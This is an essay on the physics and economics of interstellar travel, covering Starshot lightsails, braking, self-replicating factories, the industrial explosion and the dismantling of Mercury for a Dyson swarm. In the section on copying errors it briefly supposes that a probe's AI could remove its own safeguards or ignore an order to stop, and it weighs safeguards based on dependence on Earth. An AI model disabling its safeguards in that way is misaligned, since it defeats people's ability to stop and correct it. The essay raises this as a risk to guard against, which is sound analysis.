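In 2016 the technology investor Yuri Milner announced Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to send tiny sails past Proxima Centauri at 20 per cent of the speed of light. According to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, he and his foundation pledged $100 million towards showing that it could work. *The Breakthrough Starshot System Model* (Parkin, 2018), by the project's systems director, describes the cheapest design that would reach this speed. Its sail is 4.1 metres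 wide and weighs 3.6 grams, including a one-gram payload. A laser array 2.7 km across, with a peak power of 200 billion watts, would push the sail for nine minutes. The craft would first accelerate at 14,900 times Earth's gravity and would pass Proxima about 21 years later. Each launch would use 63 gigawatt-hours of energy, worth about $6 million, and only 3 per cent of it would become the craft's kinetic energy.

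Parkin's estimate of $8 billion for the array assumes that lasers cost one cent per watt. Scientific American gives the current price as $100 per watt, at which 200 billion watts of lasers would cost $20 trillion. At ten cents per watt, the total would rise only to about $19 billion, because a builder could use weaker lasers with a wider array.

The array would combine the light of about 100 million small lasers into a single beam, keeping their waves in step through a turbulent atmosphere. Researchers have combined tens of lasers in the laboratory. *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (Benford, 2026) puts the proposed array about five orders of magnitude beyond present technology in size and power. The array would also be a formidable weapon, so other countries would have to trust whoever ran it.

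The sail has to keep itself in the beam. A drift can throw it off course in milliseconds, but light takes 0.4 seconds to go from the array to the craft and back at the start, and 134 seconds by the end, so no one on the ground could correct the drift in time. Conical sails have stayed centred on a microwave beam in experiments. Flat sails, which are easier to make, could in theory do the same with fine surface patterns that redirect some of the light sideways.

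After the fly-by, a craft of a few grams would have to send its results back across four light-years. The goal is to return 100 kilobytes, about the size of one small photograph, and Benford thinks the transmission could take decades. Kelvin Long, an engineer who worked on the project, told Scientific American that this problem received less attention than the others.

In 2025 Starshot's executive director told the magazine, "We have put the program on hold". Philip Lubin, the physicist whose work inspired the project, calculates that it spent about $4.5 million on some thirty contracts. James Benford, who led its sail team, calls that figure absurd. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, he estimates the spending at $25 million, still only a quarter of the pledge, and says the foundation paused the project in 2024 but never cancelled it.

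Benford counts the first phase as a success because researchers looked for flaws that would rule the idea out and found none. He places the results at level 2 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, meaning the concept exists on paper but still needs experiments. Lubin thinks an interstellar craft would take 30 to 50 years of very hard work by many people.

### Testing the sail

The best recent evidence about sails comes from *High-Power Laser Drives Motion in Ultra-thin Photonic Crystal Lightsails* (2026), in which Norder, Keşkekler and Norte of Delft University of Technology pushed a piece of sail material with a powerful laser. The material was a sheet of silicon nitride 200 nanometres thick, several hundred times thinner than a human hair. Millions of tiny holes made the sheet reflective, and thin strips held it over a silicon base like a trampoline. The reflecting part was 2 millimetres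 wide.

A 210-watt beam moved the sheet 1.75 micrometres in about 50 millionths of a second, an average acceleration of over 100 times Earth's gravity. Earlier tests on single-layer reflectors had detected movements of only about 0.00017 micrometres. The light reached 300 million watts per square metre, about 3 per cent of what Starshot would need, and each test lasted four seconds rather than the several minutes of a Starshot launch.

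The beam also heated the middle of the sheet more than its edges. In the team's simulations, a difference of about 8°C was enough to buckle the sheet. In the experiment, within a few thousandths of a second, heat was bending it more than the pressure of the light was. The sheet survived repeated tests, but air was cooling it. Norder and colleagues expect much worse buckling in a vacuum, where a real sail would fly. They think designers could control the bending by varying the pattern of holes, but nobody has yet shown this at full size.

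The patterned sheet is also somewhat too heavy, at about 0.34 grams per square metre, calculated from their figures, against 0.2 in Parkin's design. The sail must also reflect a range of wavelengths, because the laser light appears redder to the craft as it speeds up. At 20 per cent of the speed of light, light that left the array at a wavelength of 1,060 nanometres arrives at 1,300. *Photonic Lightsails* (2025) describes a silicon nitride pattern on a silicon base that reflected more than 70 per cent of the light over a band nearly 200 nanometres wide, about 70 per cent of the range it would need.

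Norder and colleagues calculate that a sail 45 centimetres wide could carry one gram to about 90 km a second, five times as fast as Voyager, with five minutes of light from a 48-million-watt laser. The craft would reach Mars in 29 days but take 14,000 years to reach Proxima Centauri.

Larger payloads need either much more power or much more time. *Cost-Optimal Laser-Accelerated Lightsails* (Parkin, 2022) describes a 10-kilogram craft for the Solar System, with a sail 77 metres wide and a $610 million laser. At its speed of 0.1 per cent of c, it would take more than 4,000 years to reach Proxima. In 1984 the physicist Robert Forward proposed a one-tonne sail that would reach 11 per cent of c in three years, using a 65-billion-watt laser and a lens 1,000 km across. Pushing 1,000 tonnes in the same way would take 65 trillion watts, over three times the power humanity uses. Light beams are therefore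 promising for sending instruments, but using them to send people would be very expensive.

### Dust and braking

Space between the stars contains thin gas and a little dust, which endanger a fast ship. At 10 per cent of c, a grain weighing a millionth of a gram hits with 450,000 joules, about the energy of 100 grams of TNT. Most interstellar grains are far smaller, but a large ship hits many of them. The Daedalus team planned a beryllium shield of up to 50 tonnes and, near the target star, a cloud of fine particles flying ahead of the ship to break up anything larger.

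Even interstellar hydrogen would deliver about 55 watts per square metre to a Starshot sail travelling at 20 per cent of the speed of light, according to Parkin. Benford suggests turning the sail edge-on after launch so that it hits much less gas and dust. He also cites studies in which dust passes through the thin sail and does almost no damage, leaving only the payload to protect.

The same gas could slow a ship down. A magnetic sail is a large loop of superconducting wire whose field deflects charged particles, and each deflected particle pushes back on the ship. If the field stops all the gas over an area A, and the gas has density ρ, the speed after a distance x is

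v = v₀ · e^(−ρAx/m)

where m is the mass of the ship. Take a 1,000-tonne ship at 10 per cent of c, a field 1,000 km wide, and gas with 0.3 hydrogen atoms per cubic centimetre, all of them charged. The ship would slow to 1 per cent of c over about 0.6 light-years, which would take 24 years.

The drag on a magnetic sail weakens as the ship slows, so an engine would have to do the rest of the braking. With a fusion exhaust of 10,000 km a second, the total mass ratio for speeding up and stopping would fall from 400 to about 27, not counting the sail's mass. However, the real gas near the Sun is only partly charged, and nobody has flown a magnetic sail or made a superconducting loop on anything like this scale.

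Very light probes might brake with starlight instead. René Heller and Michael Hippke calculated in 2017 that a sail could stop in the Alpha Centauri system, which includes Proxima, if it arrived at no more than 4.6 per cent of c. The trip would take about 95 years, and the sail would have to weigh less than a thousandth of a gram per square metre, over 200 times lighter than Starshot's.

### When leaving later means arriving sooner

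If ships keep getting faster, a crew that leaves early may find that a later ship has overtaken it. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) counts this among the obstacles to launching an interstellar mission, but not as a permanent one. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, showed that steady progress gives a best time to leave. If speed doubles every h years, the time from now until arrival is

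T = t + (D/v₀) · 2^(−t/h)

where t is the wait before departure, D the distance and v₀ the speed available today. Waiting pays while each extra year takes more than a year off the trip. The best moment to leave comes when the trip would take h/ln 2, or 1.44 doubling times.

Kennedy assumed that the speed craft can reach doubles every 100 years, starting from 150 km a second, about nine times Voyager's speed. That doubling matches energy use growing at 1.4 per cent a year, since four times the energy gives twice the speed. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result that travellers to a star 6 light-years away should wait about 635 years, then make the journey in 145.

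At Voyager's speed, the trip to Proxima (D/v₀) would take 75,000 years. A ship would arrive earliest by leaving 902 years from now and travelling for 144 years at 2.9 per cent of c, which would get it there in 1,046 years. A crew that left a century before that date would travel at half the speed and arrive 44 years later, while one that left a century after it would arrive 28 years later. At this rate of progress, no ship from Earth could reach even the nearest star within a thousand years, whenever it left.

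Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, is much more optimistic. He finds that speed doubled every 15 years between a steam locomotive of 1804, at about 1 metre a second, and Voyager 1 in 2015. At that rate, the best plan is to wait 176 years and make the trip in 22, arriving less than two centuries from now. He also finds that once a craft can reach about 20 per cent of c, waiting for a faster one would not mean reaching Alpha Centauri sooner.

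Voyager had reached its present speed by about 1980, and no craft has left the Solar System faster since, a pause that Heller's line does not show. Like the speed of airliners, the record rose quickly and then stopped, because the fastest chemical rockets were already good and nobody paid for a different kind. Both doubling times are therefore a weak basis for forecasting. Faster research through AI could shorten the doubling time, but only if people kept building and testing engines, since a new design does not raise v₀ until it flies.

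### Grams or people

Most of the difficulty of a fusion ship comes from aiming for 10 per cent of the speed of light. At 2 per cent, with the same exhaust speed, a ship could accelerate and brake with a mass ratio of only 3.3 and reach Proxima in about 210 years. If it arrived with a mass of 1,000 tonnes, its exhaust would need about ten weeks of world energy use, instead of more than thirty years.

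An engine with a tenth of that exhaust speed could take a ship with a mass ratio of 20 to Proxima at 0.5 per cent of c, and stop it there, in about 850 years. A ship that left within the next 150 years could therefore reach a nearby star within the millennium without the full performance of Daedalus. It would still need a fusion engine that can run for years, or some other engine with an exhaust a hundred times faster than a reactor-heated rocket's.

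The first craft to reach another star will probably be a laser-pushed probe of a few grams that flies straight past. It needs no new source of energy and could be ready this century if laser prices fall far enough and someone pays for the array. Carrying people within a few centuries is physically possible, but it depends on the fusion engine and on much more industry in space. Even the 210-year ship would burn about 1,400 tonnes of helium-3 for every 1,000 tonnes that arrived.

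## Could self-copying machines build the industry this needs?

Machines that mine raw material and build more machines, including copies of themselves, could in principle produce all the ships and fuel that colonisation needs. No known law of physics forbids them, and a thousand years would be enough time even if they copied themselves slowly. But nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw materials, and its electronics would be the hardest part to copy.

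### What doubling does

A fast fusion ship that can also stop needs more energy than the world uses in thirty years. Sending one to each of the Galaxy's 100 billion or more stars would take over three trillion years of world energy use, which no economy like today's could supply from Earth. But if each ship could build others where it arrived, 37 doublings would turn one ship into more than 100 billion.

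The same arithmetic applies to industry in the Solar System. Suppose a 100-tonne seed factory lands on an asteroid one kilometre across and turns the rock into more factory. At 2 tonnes per cubic metre, the asteroid has a mass of about a billion tonnes, ten million times the seed's. The factory would have to double 23.3 times (log₂ 10,000,000) to reach that mass.

| Final mass | Doublings | If each takes a year | If each takes ten years |
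|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tonnes, a small asteroid | 23.3 | 23 years | 233 years |
| 2.4 × 10¹⁸ tonnes, the whole asteroid belt | 54.4 | 54 years | 544 years |

A seed ten times as heavy would save only 3.3 doublings, so the doubling time matters much more than the size of the seed. The seed would have to produce about 270 kg of finished machinery a day to double in a year, or 27 kg a day to double in ten years. The example assumes that all the rock is useful, that the machines don't wear out and, hardest to meet, that the factory can make all its own parts.

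### Von Neumann's universal constructor

John von Neumann, whose conversation with Ulam about accelerating progress gave the singularity its name, also worked out how a machine could copy itself. People had objected that such a machine would need to contain a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's solution was to use the description in two ways. In his design, part A builds things, part B copies descriptions, part C controls A and B, and D is a description of A, B and C only. A follows D as instructions to build a new A, B and C. B then copies D without interpreting it, and C puts the copy into the new machine and switches the machine on. Because B copies D, D doesn't have to describe itself. Living cells use DNA in much the same two ways.

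A universal constructor can build any machine made from a given set of parts, if it has a description of the machine and enough of the parts. If it is made from those parts itself, it can build another universal constructor. Von Neumann first imagined a robot in a "sea" of spare parts, picking them up one at a time and throwing back any that its instructions didn't call for. He later gave a rigorous proof using a grid that Ulam had suggested, in which every square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours.

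The proof shows that self-copying involves no contradiction, but the robot in the sea gets complicated parts ready-made. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, describes an extreme case in which a robot could "reproduce" just by putting a fuse into another robot that was otherwise complete. A factory on an asteroid would instead have to mine rock, refine it into pure materials, shape them into parts, make chips, assemble everything and test the result. As Barlow points out, a real replicator would more likely be a group of different machines that can together copy the whole group, rather than the single machine people tend to picture, which copies itself like a bacterium.

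### Closure

Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts that a self-copying system can make. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, argues in *Are self replicating machines feasible* that closure must be close to 100 per cent for matter, energy and information. The tools that make the parts also count as parts, and so do the tools that make those tools. To prove that a factory had full closure, a designer would have to list everything in it, down to the last screw, and show how the factory could make each item.

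Even if the factory on the asteroid could make 99 per cent of its mass, growing to a billion tonnes would require 10 million tonnes of parts from Earth, far more than all rockets have ever launched. Its growth could remain exponential only while those deliveries grew exponentially too, and a factory at another star would receive none.

Chips weigh little, so a factory could import them and still make most of its own mass. Making them is very difficult because it takes extremely pure silicon, hundreds of precise steps and machines that themselves contain chips. A machine that prints the most advanced chips weighs more than 150 tonnes, more than the whole seed in NASA's design. Older kinds of chip are easier to make, and Voyager 1 has crossed the Solar System with a few tens of kilobytes of memory. But a factory that runs itself far from Earth would need capable AI, which now depends on advanced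 chips. Ellery has proposed replacing transistors with vacuum tubes made from lunar materials. The tubes could control simple machinery, but a computer built from them would be far too large and use far too much power to run today's AI systems.

### Designs on paper

In the summer of 1980, the NASA study proposed a factory that would grow on the Moon from a 100-ton seed. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the team chose this mass partly because NASA could foreseeably launch it. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe how the factory would work. Five paving robots would melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory, deliver the soil and refill the pit with slag. Inside, one section would separate the soil into useful elements, another would make parts and electronics, and a third would assemble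 them. The circular factory would grow outwards, and its growth would speed up as it got larger.

Also in 1980, Vontiesenhausen and Darbro's *Self-replicating systems* set out a programme to develop and demonstrate such a system in 20 years. NASA never built one. Since no one paid for a serious attempt, the missed deadline is only weak evidence that the idea won't work.

Robert Freitas, a member of the NASA team, had already described an interstellar version. His probe would carry a seed of roughly 500 tonnes to another planetary system and take about 500 years to produce the next probe, with much of that time spent building the industry needed to make and fuel another starship. A millennium would leave the first probe little time to travel and copy itself once. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, object that Freitas's design wasn't concrete enough to show that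 his probe could work.

More recent designs start smaller and accept incomplete closure. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes landing 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. People on Earth would operate it remotely at first, and it would gradually make more of its own parts and run itself. The industry would end up with a mass of 156 to 40,000 tonnes, depending on the assumptions. If all 12 tonnes were there from the start, the mass would have to double about every five years to reach the lower figure, or about every 20 months to reach the higher one. Such forecasts are therefore very sensitive to the doubling time.

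Borgue and Hein designed a probe of under 100 kg that would use material from asteroids to copy about 70 per cent of its mass. It could copy 47 kg of itself, mainly the mining and manufacturing equipment, but not the other 23 kg, which includes computers, sensors and solar cells. The first probe would bring those parts from Earth for its descendants. To make metal parts, the probe would mix metal powder with an organic binder, print the shape and heat it. The printer would weigh 5 kg and use 50 watts, while one that fuses metal powder with a laser would weigh over 100 kg and use a kilowatt.

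A tonne of stored components would supply about 43 copies, after which copying would stop. Borgue and Hein estimate that the method becomes worthwhile for exploration missions that need more than about a dozen probes. The probes couldn't reach another star because they run on sunlight. Nuclear power sources would be difficult to make from asteroids, because a million tonnes of asteroid rock contain only 100 to 350 kg of radioactive fuel. Even this modest design needs methods of mining and printing in near-weightlessness that engineers have hardly tested.

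Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, is more optimistic. He expects self-replication before interstellar propulsion, and suggests that a probe could build nuclear reactors from lunar material. He gives the example of Magnox, an early British reactor that ran on natural uranium, so the probe would not have to enrich its fuel, which is difficult. The proposal addresses one gap in closure, but it is still only a design.

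### Working hardware

Existing self-copying machines are built from complicated parts. Several laboratories have made small robots that assemble others from ready-made modules. RepRap, a 3D printer that volunteers began developing in 2005, can print many of its own plastic parts, but people have to supply the motors and electronics and put it together. Ellery's group has 3D-printed parts for electric motors, one of the components RepRap can't make for itself.

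Robots have also helped to make robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary reported that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc was opening a factory where industrial robots would make more robots, with 100 people supervising. The site was highly automated but had low closure, because other factories supplied the materials and components.

Astronauts have 3D-printed plastic objects on the International Space Station. Two spacecraft, Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx, have brought back a combined total of about 127 grams of asteroid material. A seed that doubled in a year would need to process more than 2,000 times that amount every day.

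### The industrial explosion

The world economy already makes all its own mines, steelworks, chip factories and machine tools. It lacks full closure only because it can't manufacture workers. If AI and robots could do all the workers' jobs, the whole economy would become a self-copying machine, and its physical output would grow very fast. This period of growth is called the industrial explosion, and it is the main link between a singularity in research and the industry that space colonisation needs.

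In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect physical output to double every few years or even every few months. Their basic example is an automated factory that takes two years to build another. If three-quarters of the factories build more factories and the rest make other goods, the number of factories grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half. They get a faster rate from costs. A $100,000 robot that does work worth $250,000 a year would pay for itself within six months, after allowing for power, computing and repairs.

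Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, bases his estimate on American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He combines them with another of von Neumann's ideas, a method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can expand when it puts all its output back into growth. In a simplified form, the method finds the growth rate g that satisfies

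x = A·x + (g + δ)·B·x

x is a list of every industry's output, A·x is the materials they use up, B·x is the equipment they need, and δ is the share of equipment that wears out each year. In an economy with only one industry, if a dollar's worth of machinery makes 90 cents' worth of new machinery a year and 10 cents' worth wears out, g is 0.8 and the economy doubles in about ten months. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* gives almost the same rate, 0.79, for factories running as hard as they could in a national emergency.

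| Binder's assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Present production methods, with all output reinvested | about a year |
| The same, with construction delays | well under two years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | nearer two years |
| Methods chosen for fast growth, including older ones | four to eight months |

*The AI industrial explosion part 3* provides the last estimate. All the estimates describe an economy that has already reorganised itself around growth, and reaching that point would take longer. Binder calculates that electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in two.

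Some estimates of the doubling time are much shorter. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that peak doubling times might be days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also discuss a case for weekly doubling. The fly comparison is weak evidence because a fly eats food that other organisms have made, much as von Neumann's robot uses ready-made parts, while an economy has to mine and refine its own materials.

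All of these estimates assume that AI can do nearly all human work, including physical work. Binder thinks capable robots would quickly follow, since skilled operators can already do delicate work through remote-controlled machines. But Ellery thinks today's language models are poorly suited to the physical world because they don't learn by sensing and moving through it. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

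Binder's result also doesn't show that a small factory could copy itself. It applies to a national economy whose buildings and machines weigh billions of tonnes, and nobody knows how small a piece of that economy could still make all its own parts. The minimum size may not matter much for industry in the Solar System. If output doubled every year, it would grow a thousandfold in ten years, and a 100,000-tonne seed would then take the same share of output as a 100-tonne seed would now. Size matters much more for reaching other stars, because with the fusion engine from the previous section, getting 100,000 tonnes up to 10 per cent of the speed of light and stopping it again would require a starting mass of 40 million tonnes.

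### What could slow growth

Energy limits how long growth can continue on Earth. Humanity uses about 0.01 per cent as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight, so its use would match that supply after about 13 doublings. An economy that doubled every year would reach this limit in about 13 years. It would then have to stop growing or move into space. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output there could supply over a billion times today's energy use.

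Materials would probably slow growth without stopping it. A hundredfold increase in energy use from solar panels would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper at present rates, but known and expected deposits hold 6.6 billion. The Earth's crust contains thousands of times more, but at very low concentrations. Binder finds that even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed two to three times as much equipment, his growth rate of 0.79 would fall by only about 0.02. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil.

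Chip production could be a tighter limit. A commenter on Binder's work argued that doubling the output of advanced chips every year would be difficult because the industry is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could afford to spend heavily on them. That addresses the cost of expanding chip production but not how long it would take.

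Regulation would also slow growth, although Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* reports that Binder still finds roughly annual doubling under heavy regulation. Binder, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a ban on the robots would fail because any country that allowed them would soon outgrow the rest. Their argument is less convincing for the early years, when a few countries would control the supply of advanced chips and could withhold them.

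Physical trials may cause the longest delays in space. OSIRIS-REx took seven years to bring its sample back to Earth. AI could redesign an asteroid factory in an afternoon, but it might have to wait years to learn why the previous one failed. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could plan better experiments and replace some with simulations. Simulations would help least with problems nobody had thought to simulate. But a thousand years leaves time for repeated failures. If ten attempts took seven years each, and the factory that finally worked doubled every ten years, it would still consume the small asteroid about 300 years from now.

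### Copying errors and runaway growth

A machine that copies itself could also copy its faults. If a fault made one machine copy faster or ignore an order to stop, its descendants would eventually outnumber the others, as in natural selection. Carl Sagan and the astronomer William Newman argued in 1983 that no prudent civilisation would build self-replicating interstellar probes. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of a danger closer to Earth, that someone could design fast-copying machines with no natural predators.

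Engineers could make errors in the instructions extremely rare. For example, each machine could calculate a 256-bit code from its instructions and start only if this matched the code calculated from the original. The chance that a random error would pass this test is about one in 10⁷⁷. Physical errors need other checks. A worn gauge can make every part it measures inaccurate, but machines could recalibrate their gauges against the wavelength of a laser.

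These checks work best when the design never changes. But *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) says the main challenge for a probe's AI is adapting the design to whatever materials it finds in each planetary system. An AI that can redesign the next generation might also remove its safeguards, even if the copying process is perfect. Ellery accepts that the AI would have to be capable enough to run the probe but constrained enough to do no harm. He calls for "ethical AI" but doesn't show how to achieve it.

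Runaway machines would still need material and energy, and people could look for the heat they gave off. But exponential growth looks small until late. Ten doublings before they consumed the whole asteroid belt, the machines would have used only about a thousandth of it. If they doubled every year, people would then have ten years to stop them.

A more reliable safeguard is to make the machines depend on something they can't produce. Borgue and Hein's probes would stop copying when they ran out of chips from Earth. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a lunar factory that would receive much of the information it needs to copy itself from Earth, so people could stop it by ending the transmission. Either method could work in the Solar System. At Proxima Centauri, a factory would wait eight and a half years for a reply from Earth, and one that needed chips from Earth could hardly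 grow at all. Probes meant to multiply at other stars would have to do without this safeguard.

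## Could one solar system send probes to every reachable galaxy?

The Sun gives out enough energy in a day to launch small self-replicating probes towards hundreds of millions of galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg showed this in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), using a design that begins by turning Mercury into solar collectors. Their energy figures are sound, but the probes are much more doubtful, because most could not stop on arrival as designed, and even the fastest would take millions of years to reach another large galaxy.

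### A 30-gram replicator

Armstrong and Sandberg use what they call exploratory engineering, which asks which machines the known laws of physics allow without showing how to build them. They assume people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and to automate any task they can perform. Nature has produced self-copying organisms and intelligence, so they expect people to master both "over the next few millennia", which may be too late for a thousand-year deadline. Automation makes the size of a project unimportant, since machines can build more machines until there are enough to take a planet apart.

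Each probe carries a replicator that weighs 30 grams, including its AI. The smallest acorn weighs about a gram, and it grows into an oak that uses sunlight to make more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a replicator that walks on many legs like a centipede and draws minerals out of rock with roots. Its instructions would weigh very little, since DNA stores about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram. But an acorn needs soil, air and water, and no organism grows on a bare asteroid. They cite a detailed design by Freitas for a 500-tonne replicator, which they treat as an upper limit. It is 17 million times as heavy as theirs and would take proportionally more energy to launch.

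The rest of the probe could not be copied from nature either. Nature has no engine that can stop an object moving at a large fraction of the speed of light, and no organism is known to have survived a billion years in space.

### Stopping on arrival

The launcher stays at home, but the probe has to carry whatever slows it down. At these speeds the rocket equation becomes

m₀/m₁ = exp[artanh(v/c) / u]

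where u is the exhaust speed as a fraction of c, and artanh is the inverse of the hyperbolic tangent. For a fission rocket that splits 90 per cent of its uranium, u is about 0.04. Stopping from half the speed of light then takes a mass ratio of about a million, so a 30-gram replicator needs a 31-tonne probe.

| Braking engine | Exhaust speed | Probe mass to stop from 50% of c | From 80% of c | From 99% of c |
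|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antimatter | 57% of c | 79 g | 208 g | 3.2 kg |
| Fusion | 8.4% of c | 20 kg | 13.6 tonnes | 1.3 billion tonnes |
| Fission | 4.0% of c | 31 tonnes | 32 million tonnes | more than Jupiter |

Armstrong and Sandberg chose a 35-tonne fission probe travelling at 50 per cent of the speed of light, a 15-tonne fusion probe at 80 per cent and a 5 kg antimatter probe at 99 per cent, with all three masses rounded up.

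They name rocket efficiency as one of the design's two weakest points. If only half the uranium split, the fission probe would weigh about 3,400 tonnes. They also assume a fusion exhaust two and a half times as fast as the one planned for Daedalus. With the Daedalus exhaust, a probe braking from 80 per cent of the speed of light would weigh about 6 billion tonnes, while one braking from 50 per cent would weigh 430 tonnes. A weaker engine would therefore matter much less for slower probes.

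A fission engine also can't shrink to 30 grams, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of fuel. For a bare sphere of uranium-235, that is about 50 kg. Surrounding the fuel with materials that slow neutrons or reflect them back can reduce it to around a kilogram, but those materials add weight. If the engine cut out when the probe's mass had fallen to 50 kg, the probe would still be moving at 29 per cent of the speed of light. If the engine ran until the mass reached 1 kg, the probe would still be moving at 14 per cent. Engineers could instead use a heavier probe that finished at 50 kg, but launching it would take about 1,700 times as much energy.

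Some fuels would also decay on the way. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 704 million years. A probe launched at half the speed of light would take over two billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light-years away, and would lose more than four-fifths of its uranium-235 during the trip. Uranium-238 lasts six times as long, but the probe would need a reactor to turn it into plutonium before braking. The fusion design burns tritium, which has a half-life of 12 years. Tritium decays into helium-3, which also fuses with deuterium, but only at higher temperatures. Antimatter doesn't decay, but the probe would have to keep it from touching anything for the whole trip.

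Armstrong and Sandberg argue that if we can make a payload inert enough for a trip between stars, we can probably make one inert enough for a trip between galaxies. The cold helps, since chemical reactions almost stop at a few degrees above absolute zero. But Armstrong and Sandberg also assume that the probe repairs itself after collisions. A probe that does repairs is not inert, and it would need a power source that lasts as long as the trip, while no spacecraft has yet worked for even a century.

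### Forty probes for each galaxy

Dust is the other weak point that Armstrong and Sandberg name. They suppose that a probe can survive an impact of 800,000 joules, about the energy of a grenade blast. At 99 per cent of c, a grain weighing one and a half billionths of a gram hits that hard. To expect one probe to get through, the number to launch is

R = e^(d·A·ρ)

where d is the distance, A the area of the probe's front and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. They set d at 4.09 gigaparsecs, or 13.3 billion light-years (the preprint has "megaParsecs" here, a misprint). With A at one square centimetre and ρ at 2.79 × 10⁻²⁸ per cubic centimetre, they get 30.7, and they round this up to 40 probes for each galaxy. At the two lower speeds the answer is below 2, so they send a pair.

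The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so a small error in the dust estimate can change that number greatly. With ten times as much dust, the farthest galaxies would need about 7 × 10¹⁴ probes each instead of 31. Launching that many at every galaxy would take the swarm's entire output for more than four billion years.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes the dust stays at its present density, when the expansion of space will thin it out. With that corrected, the same figures give three or four probes for each of the farthest galaxies, or about 250,000 if there is ten times as much dust. The formula doesn't support Armstrong and Sandberg's claim that ten times the dust would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group. Even without the correction, 40 probes per galaxy would be enough at that density out to about 1.4 billion light-years,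 a region with some five million galaxies. The dust figure is also rough, because it starts from an upper limit that astronomers set with X-rays from a single quasar and extends it to larger grains with an assumed rule.

The assumed frontal area of one square centimetre is harder to defend, because a 35-tonne uranium probe that narrow would be a rod 18 km long. A shorter, wider probe would hit more dust grains, though a heavy one could also survive larger impacts. In *Space races* (2018), a later report on how fast a civilisation could spread, Sandberg found that braking usually limits heavy probes more than dust does.

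Dust in our Galaxy could make the plan impossible within a thousand years. It is much denser there than between galaxies, and Armstrong and Sandberg concede that launching directly from the Sun may be unfeasible. They suggest staging points a few kiloparsecs outside the Galaxy, which they say would add little time on a cosmic scale. But one kiloparsec is 3,260 light-years, so nothing could reach such a point by the year 3026. Gas in the Galaxy is also dangerous. By Sandberg's formula, it would heat the front of a probe moving at 99 per cent of the speed of light with over a million watts per square metre, about 850 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. He calculates that a thin rod could lose that much heat through its sides.

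### Taking Mercury apart

Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that a growing civilisation would eventually surround its star with structures that capture its light. A rigid shell would not hold together, so later designs use a Dyson swarm, which consists of many solar collectors in separate orbits. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* explains that Dyson considered using Jupiter for material, but taking it apart would use about 800 years of the Sun's entire output. Taking Mercury apart would use only 79 minutes of that output, according to the figures Armstrong and Sandberg use. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at the planet's distance from the Sun, would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

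They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface and assume that:

- the collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into useful power;
- a tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, at 9 million joules a kilogram;
- half the material is suitable for collectors;
- processing it and moving it into orbit takes five years.

The first square kilometre of collectors would supply about 3 billion watts and lift roughly 33 kg of material a second from Mercury. Over five years it would lift about 5 million tonnes, enough to build some 670 square kilometres of new collectors, which can then power the next round. Mercury would be completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. *Likely not even a microDyson*, a blog post by Sandberg, credits the idea of this feedback to Robert Bradbury and adds that dismantling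 gas giants would take a few centuries.

To grow from one square kilometre to the full swarm, the collectors must double about 55 times, or once every seven months. That rate is within the range Binder estimated for an automated economy on Earth, near its fast end. The calculation covers energy, material and a fixed delay, but assumes that the mines and factories grow just as quickly. If the collectors doubled every two years, the swarm would take 110 years to build. If they doubled every ten years, it would take about 550, still within the millennium.

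Heat would slow the work down much more. Towards the end, the swarm would beam a large part of the Sun's output to a planet 4,900 km across. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a pseudonymous essay, calculates that if all of the Sun's output reached the surface as heat, Mercury would have to be at about 97,000°C to radiate it away. No launch equipment could survive that. If the surface had to stay below 1,700°C, roughly where rock and iron melt, and half the energy went into lifting material while the other half became heat, taking the planet apart would take about 840 years. If only a tenth of the energy went into lifting, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, it would take about 7,600 years.

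However, the swarm may not need a planet's worth of material. Armstrong and Sandberg expect most of it to be mirrors about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a light frame. Enough iron film of that thickness to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance would weigh about a third as much as Ceres, the largest asteroid. In a conference talk, *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Armstrong (2018) said that builders would probably use large asteroids instead of Mercury, and would finish in 15 years or less. Small bodies are also easier to keep cool, because they have more surface area for their mass and lifting material off them takes little energy.

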